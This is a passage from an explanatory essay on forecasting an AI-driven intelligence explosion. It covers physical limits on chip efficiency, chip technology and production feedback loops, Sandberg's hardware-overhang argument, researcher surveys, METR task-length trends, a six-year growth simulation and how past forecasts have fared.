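To turn erasures into calculations, Forethought assumes 8-bit numbers. A calculation takes in two of them and gives out one, so it erases eight bits, plus a few for the steps in between, which Forethought rounds to ten in all. A joule could then pay for 3 × 10¹⁹ calculations. Chips manage about 10¹³ today, so the room for improvement is

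$$\frac{3 \times 10^{20}}{10 \times 10^{13}} = 3 \times 10^{6}$$

This is 6.5 orders of magnitude, which Forethought gives as roughly six. The calculation is simple and rests on solid physics, but it shows only what physics permits, and nobody knows how to build such a chip. Forethought calls the study a rough research note. The ceiling could also be higher, because Landauer's limit does not apply to reversible computing, which avoids erasing information.

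The nearer limit applies to the current kind of chip. *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) adds up the energy a chip needs to switch its transistors and charge the wires between them. It estimates that efficiency could reach about 200 times that of Nvidia's H100, with a range of 50 to 1,000 times. The H100 dates from 2022, so newer chips have already made some of this gain.

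A 200-fold improvement is fewer than eight doublings. With a three-month floor and one doubling per turn, the loop would use them up less than five years after it started. Going further would require a different kind of chip, and probably new machines and factories to make it. The longest delays in the industry would then come just when hardware was improving fastest, so the floor table's figure of 7.75 years to a millionfold improvement is very optimistic.

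Ho and colleagues note that energy makes up a small part of the cost of computing, so chips could keep getting cheaper for some time after their energy efficiency stops rising. Eventually electricity would become the main expense, and the limit on efficiency would then also limit how far the price of computing could fall.

The chip production loop can grow even if chips don't improve. Forethought estimates that AI chips could use 100 times their early-2025 share of the world's electricity, and that solar power on Earth could raise the total energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these increases would allow roughly 300,000 times as many chips, and capturing all the sun's energy from space would allow a further billionfold increase.

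### What parity would start

Researcher parity would probably be enough to speed up the chip technology loop greatly. Krishna and colleagues estimate that a leading chip now takes 18 to 36 months to design. Making it then takes about six months. If design took no time, the loop could run four to seven times as often, provided that the first small batches of chips went to the machine researchers. At parity, machines can do every research task, so task bottlenecks would no longer slow the research, and the growing number of machines could outpace diminishing returns.

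The acceleration would slow once waiting made up most of each turn. After that, hardware would improve at a fast and fairly steady rate unless each turn brought a bigger gain than the last or the machines found ways to shorten the wait. The gains from new designs alone would eventually run out, and the loop would then depend on new manufacturing processes, which take years. This could still be an intelligence explosion in the sense of rapid, self-feeding growth. Ord warns that even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade's worth of human-only progress every year.

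Machines that matched human researchers would not start the chip production loop, because its physical work needs capable robots. The machines might design factories that are faster to build, but people would still have to build them, and TSMC is already short of construction workers. *The industrial explosion* tentatively estimates that, with today's physical technology and plenty of machine thinking, the number of robots could double in about a year.

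Forethought gives the chip production loop an 80% chance of accelerating once it is running, compared with 65% for the chip technology loop, because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots even if technology doesn't improve. In Forethought's most gradual scenario, neither software nor chip technology can sustain an acceleration, so the explosion has to wait for the chip production loop. Progress then starts at about its 2020 to 2024 pace and eventually speeds up until AI capabilities double within months or less.

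## Whether the start can be predicted from trends

The oldest way to date an intelligence explosion is to extend the steady improvement of computers until they match the brain. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, attributed versions of this argument to Solomonoff, Moravec and the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg set it out with example dates:

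1. Moore's law will lead to cheap computers as powerful as a human brain, by 2040, say.
2. Once such computers are cheap, programmers will need no more than 30 years to make a machine as intelligent as a person.
3. That machine will set off an intelligence explosion.

The explosion should then come by 2070. In Shulman and Sandberg's version, people need only about two decades to write the software, and human-level AI probably arrives before 2060. The argument is attractive because nobody has to know how the software will work. The date comes from a hardware trend and a guess at how long programmers will take once computers are powerful enough.

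### The hardware argument, 16 years on

Cheap brain-scale computers probably already exist. Forethought estimates that a person's learning takes about 10²⁴ calculations. Spread over 30 years, or about a billion seconds, that is 10¹⁵ calculations a second. Moravec's 1998 estimate was lower, about 10¹⁴ instructions a second, and he expected cheap machines to reach it in the 2020s. Nvidia's H100 chip does about 10¹⁵ calculations a second with 16-bit numbers. It came out in 2022, 18 years before Sandberg's example date, and costs far less than an engineer's yearly salary.

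These estimates of the brain could be badly wrong, because nobody knows how much of what happens inside a neuron matters for thinking. If the brain does 100 times as many calculations as estimated, and hardware performance doubles every two years, a single chip will match it about 13 years later than the estimates imply, in 2035, still before 2040.

The premise about software is harder to judge. Sandberg noted in 2010 that computing power had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science 20-fold, without an equally radical improvement in machine intelligence. Better hardware had helped with chess, text processing and computer vision, but better software often brought bigger improvements. Since then, the effects of hardware and software have become harder to separate. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the neural network design behind today's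 language models. It brings large gains when developers train with a lot of computing power and fairly small ones when they don't, so it would have been of little use in 1990.

Matching the brain's computing power is probably the wrong milestone for predicting human-level AI, because machines need far more computation than people to learn. Forethought supposes that the first AI as good as top human experts might take 10²⁹ calculations to train, 100,000 times as many as a person's brain performs in 30 years of learning. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at full speed could do the brain's calculations in about three hours, but the training run would take it about 30 years. The date of human-level AI therefore depends on how many chips companies buy and how quickly they make training more efficient, and the brain's computing power is a poor guide to both.

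Sandberg thought the last premise moderately plausible, because owners could copy a skilled AI and run it fast, and because people did not evolve to be good at AI research. Forecasters were more doubtful. METR (2025) ran a pilot survey of eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, generalists with unusually good records of prediction. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the median expert gave a 20% chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. The superforecasters' figure rose only to 18% if AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. Both groups answered in 2025. The threefold speed-up they doubted looks less remote now that METR has estimated a twofold speed-up at Anthropic, but that estimate covers only one company and tasks that are easy to specify.

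### Early and gradual, or late and sudden

In reply to the hardware argument, Shulman and Sandberg argued that how sudden the explosion would be depends on whether software or hardware is the harder part.

Sandberg thought software might be harder because some steps have to happen in order. AI needs new algorithms, which are rare and depend on insights that do not come faster when more people look for them. He thought 10,000 people working for one year probably could not beat 1,000 people working for ten. Researchers also have to design and run an experiment before they can build on its result. Trammell's argument about engineers in a robot factory, which Epoch AI published in 2026, has the same structure. If Sandberg was right, progress in AI would be slow, irregular and hard to predict while chips kept getting cheaper.

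Suppose that in some year a company can first afford the hardware to run one human-level AI, and that the price of computing halves every two years. The table shows what the same money buys if nobody can write the software until later.

| Years until someone writes the software | Copies the company can run at once |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 32 |
| 20 | About 1,000 |
| 30 | About 33,000 |

The extra copies are the hardware overhang. After a 30-year wait, the company would go from no machine researchers to 33,000 as soon as the software worked, which would make a sudden intelligence explosion possible.

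If hardware is harder than software, the first human-level AI will use all of the biggest computer its builders can afford. Sandberg imagined the future counterpart of Sequoia, a supercomputer of the time, or Google's servers. Two years later the same money would buy enough hardware for two copies, and two years after that for four, so the explosion would begin early and at first grow only as fast as hardware improved. Sandberg concluded that optimists about software should expect an early, gradual explosion and pessimists a late, sudden one. He thought it hard to argue coherently for one that was both late and smooth.

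He considered the late case more dangerous. A single insight could set off the explosion after decades of disappointment. That would leave little time to make the machines docile and give the first builder strong reasons to compromise on safety. One remedy would be to solve the software problems while hardware was still scarce. Another would be to speed up work on brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer, but emulations could arrive into an overhang too. He doubted that anyone would want to slow down Moore's law.

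Neither case describes the present very well. The early case leaves out how much more computation it takes to train an AI than to run one. A training run of 10²⁹ calculations spread over three months needs chips that do about 1.3 × 10²² calculations a second. If a trained copy needs 10¹⁵ a second, like the brain, the same chips can run 13 million copies when training ends. If it needs 1,000 times as much as the brain, they can run 13,000. Either way, there would be a large overhang even though hardware had determined the date.

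Companies already use spare chips to run weaker systems that do part of the research, whereas the late case assumes that these chips do none until human-level software exists. Each improvement in the weaker systems uses up some of the overhang in advance, so the acceleration should be more gradual than Sandberg feared. Anthropic's progress sped up before its models could replace its researchers, which fits this account better than either case from 2010.

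An overhang is also less useful to the hardware loop than to the software loop, because it consists of computing power and not factories.

### Asking researchers for a date

AI Impacts, a research group, has run four rounds of its survey on HLMI and the automation of every occupation. An article in the Hungarian business press, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), reports that the group collected the newest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. The table shows when respondents saw a 50% chance of each milestone. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* gives the two earlier dates for occupations.

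| Survey | HLMI | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

In the first survey, in 2016, researchers forecast HLMI for 2061, so the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18 in eight years. Most of the change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and OpenAI released ChatGPT between them. Extending this trend to predict that the next survey's date will be 2037 would also be a mistake, because researchers who expected their own forecasts to keep moving earlier would already have given an earlier date.

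According to the survey paper, the definitions and the form of the questions may explain part of the gap. The gap has almost halved since 2022, so subtracting a fixed number of years can't correct for the wording.

The survey also has a narrow sample. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after the group removed people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at these venues. The answers are old too, from a time when AI wrote only a few per cent of Anthropic's code.

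Changing the definition spreads the dates further. The older survey by Müller and Bostrom, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, which asked only when AI could do most professions as well as a typical human, found even odds around 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel uses a much stricter definition of AGI, and its median date is 2050, according to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. Lee compares this with two earlier dates. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project expects AI that can take over an AI company's coding in 2028, and the *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts "AGI 2027" without defining it.

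In an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers, 22% said that AGI already existed, while more than half thought reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), an article on a Romanian technology site, the poll defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training.

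None of these questions is about hardware research alone. HLMI also covers physical jobs, so it could come well after researcher parity, while a partial-automation threshold could be reached before parity. The Forecasting Research Institute's date depends on whichever non-physical occupation is hardest to automate, which may not be chip design.

### Extending the trend in task length

Forecasts based on trends in measured ability depend less on guesses about distant dates. The best-known measure is METR's, which tracks how long a task AI can complete, counted in the hours a human expert would need. According to Chan and colleagues, this length at first doubled about every seven months, and has doubled about every three months since 2024. They extend the faster trend and tentatively conclude that by mid-2028 AI will complete research projects that would take an expert several months.

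The predicted date depends heavily on the success rate required and on how quickly task length doubles. In early 2026, the best public models had a 50% chance of completing a 12-hour task and an 80% chance of completing a 1.5-hour task. A three-month project is about 500 hours of work. To reach that length, task length would have to double 5.4 times at the 50% success rate and 8.4 times at the 80% rate.

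| Success rate on three-month projects | Doubling every 3 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Mid-2027 | Spring 2029 |
| 80% | Spring 2028 | Early 2031 |

The starting point matters much less. METR's range for the 12-hour figure was 5 to 61 hours, but at three months per doubling, using either end of that range instead of 12 hours moves the date by only four to seven months.

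Another trend is much less dramatic. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers, who judged how well AI did more than 6,000 text-based tasks from American occupations. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, the success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If this continues, AI will succeed 88–97% of the time on most text-based tasks by 2030. Mertens and colleagues found that AI improved gradually across a wide range of tasks, with little sign of "crashing waves", in which it suddenly masters a narrow set of them.

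The two trends can both be right. If the success rate falls only slowly as tasks get longer, a small gain in that rate at every length greatly increases the length at which an agent succeeds half the time. But the trends have different implications for a chip company. An agent that can sometimes finish a three-month project may still fail one short task in ten, and the workers in the study judged only whether the result was good enough to use, a much lower standard than a design must meet before tape-out.

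Neither trend can be applied directly to hardware research. Both are based on work that people do at a computer and can judge soon afterwards, while a process engineer may wait weeks for a wafer to learn whether an idea worked. Chip designers also depend on a factory's confidential data, which a general test cannot include. Nobody knows the starting level or the doubling time for hardware research, but it might have the same doubling time as software and start from a lower level. If, for illustration, AI could do only 15-minute tasks in process engineering in early 2026, it would be 5.6 doublings behind the 12-hour figure, which is about a year and a half at the recent pace and more than three years at the older one.

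### Why software will probably come first

AI companies will probably automate their own software research before anyone automates chip research. The work is entirely digital, and Forethought notes that the companies can generate the training data and observe their own workflows. Chan and colleagues add that many parts of AI research have clear measures of success, and that automating it would give a company a major advantage over its competitors. Software research also produces results sooner than hardware research, so a company that wants faster progress has more reason to start with software.

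Most of the thinking in chip research is digital too. However, training data is hard to collect because chip researchers do not work at AI companies and much of what they know passes from master to apprentice. Their tasks are also more varied, and many experiments must be done in a factory. Chip production comes last in Forethought's order because it needs robots, which have improved slowly.

This order makes it hard to extrapolate past trends. People did most of the work that improved chips and software, so the trends reflect how fast people could do it. Once machines take over software research, the old rate no longer applies.

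Chan and colleagues calculated what might happen after full automation of that research. They averaged the central estimates for three fields of AI, which imply that each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the previous one. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, as it does at today's pace. Nine doublings then take

$$4.5 \times \frac{1 - 0.76^{9}}{1 - 0.76} \approx 17 \text{ months}$$

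and software is 512 times better. Someone who extended today's trend for the same 17 months would expect fewer than four doublings and a 14-fold improvement.

These estimates are shaky. In two of the three fields, the 90% range includes values at which progress would slow after automation. The estimates also come from a period when computing power was growing quickly, which may have made the returns to software research look higher than they would be with a fixed supply of chips.

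If the calculation is roughly right, hardware research would also speed up, even if machines took over no new tasks in it. In this model, software that is 512 times better lets the same chips run 512 times as many machine researchers. If machines did 5% of hardware research and the owners spread the new researchers evenly over all their work, hardware research would go 1.4 times as fast under the Cobb-Douglas formula. With a 20% share, it would go 3.5 times as fast. Chip performance would therefore start improving faster soon after the software loop took off, and no one could predict that date from past chip data.

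A bend in the trend might not last. In a scenario that Forethought calls "bumpy", the software loop raises effective computing power about a thousandfold and then slows down, and the chip technology and chip production loops follow later and more gradually. A forecaster who fitted a curve during the rise would expect them too early, and one who fitted it during the slowdown would probably expect them too late.

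The trend in the length of tasks AI can complete has already changed once. Over two years, that length would grow 11-fold if it doubled every seven months and 256-fold if it doubled every three months.

### The six-year simulation

Davidson and colleagues calibrated a simple simulation to recent trends in AI progress, and growth became infinite within six years. The simulation begins with a shock in which machines take over all software research and 5% of the work in every other sector. The six years are counted from that shock, so the result doesn't predict when the shock will happen.

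Their simplified condition for explosive growth shows why the combination is enough. The contributions of software research, hardware research, other research and the production of goods have to add up to more than 1, and with these shares they are

$$1 + (5 \times 0.05) + (0.5 \times 0.05) + 0.05 \approx 1.33$$

Growth explodes only if the total exceeds 1. Fully automating software research brings it to exactly 1, so a little automation elsewhere pushes it over. Without any automation of software research, the other terms add up to only about 0.33. With 5% automation elsewhere, machines would have to do at least 68% of software research for growth to explode, and just above that share the explosion would take much longer than six years.

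The six years start on the day of the shock, when machines take over all software research. If that happened in mid-2028, the model would reach infinity by mid-2034, and if it happened in 2040, by 2046. Chan and colleagues' extrapolation does not give the date of the shock, because a machine that completes many months-long projects may still leave some parts of the research to people. The infinity is also an artefact of the mathematics, since by Ord's theorem it could not happen as long as each generation of chips took some minimum time to make. The model's useful result is that if software research were fully automated, very little automation outside software could be enough for an intelligence explosion.

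### When hardware research might cross the threshold

No chip company publishes the share of its research that machines do, so this example uses made-up numbers. Suppose machines do 5% of hardware research today. If their share grows by 3 percentage points a year, it reaches 20% in 5 years and 100% in about 32. If it doubles every year, it reaches 20% in 2 years and 100% in about 4.3.

The machines' share cannot keep doubling to the end, because the last tasks are likely to be the hardest. A more realistic path has the *odds*, the machines' share divided by the people's share, doubling every year. At 5% the odds are 1 to 19. The share at first grows almost as fast as it would by doubling, then flattens out.

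| Automated share of hardware research | Rises 3 points a year | Share doubles yearly | Odds double yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 years | 2 years | 2.2 years |
| 50% | 15 years | 3.3 years | 4.2 years |
| 99% | 31 years | 4.3 years | 10.9 years |
| 100% | 32 years | 4.3 years | Never |

All three paths cross 20% within three years of one another, but their dates for 99% are up to 27 years apart. So if partial automation is enough to start the hardware loop, the start is easier to forecast than researcher parity. If the tasks left to people are a serious bottleneck, the threshold is higher, and the start date depends so much on the last few tasks that it can hardly be forecast.

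The timing also depends on the starting share, which the illustrative estimates for late 2026 put at 3% to 16%. If the share grows by 3 percentage points a year, it reaches 20% in almost six years from the low estimate and in 16 months from the high one. If it doubles every year, it gets there in about three years from the low estimate and about four months from the high one.

The share could also grow much faster than in any of these paths. Anthropic's figure for work that AI completed with only high-level supervision doubled about once a month between March and August 2026. At that pace, the share in hardware research would go from 5% to 20% in two months. Chip companies are unlikely to move that fast, since they keep the same engineers and tools on a chip in development for a year or more. But a forecaster who in March expected Anthropic's figure to rise a few points a year would have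 been wrong by August.

Even an exact crossing date would not settle when the explosion became noticeable, because growth accelerates so slowly just above the threshold.

### How past forecasts have done

According to doc.surf's *Technological singularity*, Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if machines surpassed people before 2005 or after 2030, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted in 2005 that a singularity would occur by 2045. Neither deadline has passed, and Sandberg's example dates are even later. A common weakness of forecasts from hardware trends is that their dates are so distant that forecasters seldom learn whether they were right.

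Shorter-term forecasts are easier to check. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) reviewed 18 months of them. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had underestimated it by less. The leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. A forecaster who assumed that whatever these leaders promised within six months would take six to 18 months would have done well.

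Todd made the same mistake himself. In March 2025 he argued that four drivers of progress would keep working through 2028: training on more data, reinforcement learning, more computation at the time of use, and better software around AI agents. So far all four have. But his estimates of what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 if the trend continued were too low. He identified the causes correctly but misjudged the speed, which matters more for predicting a date.

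Other evaluations of past forecasts also found a bias toward underestimating progress, with exceptions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Epoch AI found that a survey's median forecast for 2025 was mostly right on benchmarks related to AI research, but the respondents were unusually bullish, and half of them expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. These results are consistent with forecasters having recently done best when they assumed fast progress.

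According to Lee, the *State of AI Report* graded its own predictions more strictly, counting one with several conditions as correct only if all of them came true. Of last year's ten predictions, two were right, five partly right and three wrong.

All these scores measure abilities that people can test on a computer. Most of them rose faster than expected, while chips took as long as ever to make. Forecasters therefore have good reason to predict earlier dates for the automation of software research and some chip design, but not for the completion of a new factory.

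A forecast about the hardware loop would also be difficult to score. Lee complains that nobody will be able to score "AGI 2027" a year later because it comes without a definition. A prediction that machines will do 20% of hardware research by 2030 has a similar problem. Two chip companies could disagree about how to count the routing that software has done for decades, or whether an AI's rejected designs are part of the work, and so reach opposite conclusions about whether the same engineering team had met the 20% mark.
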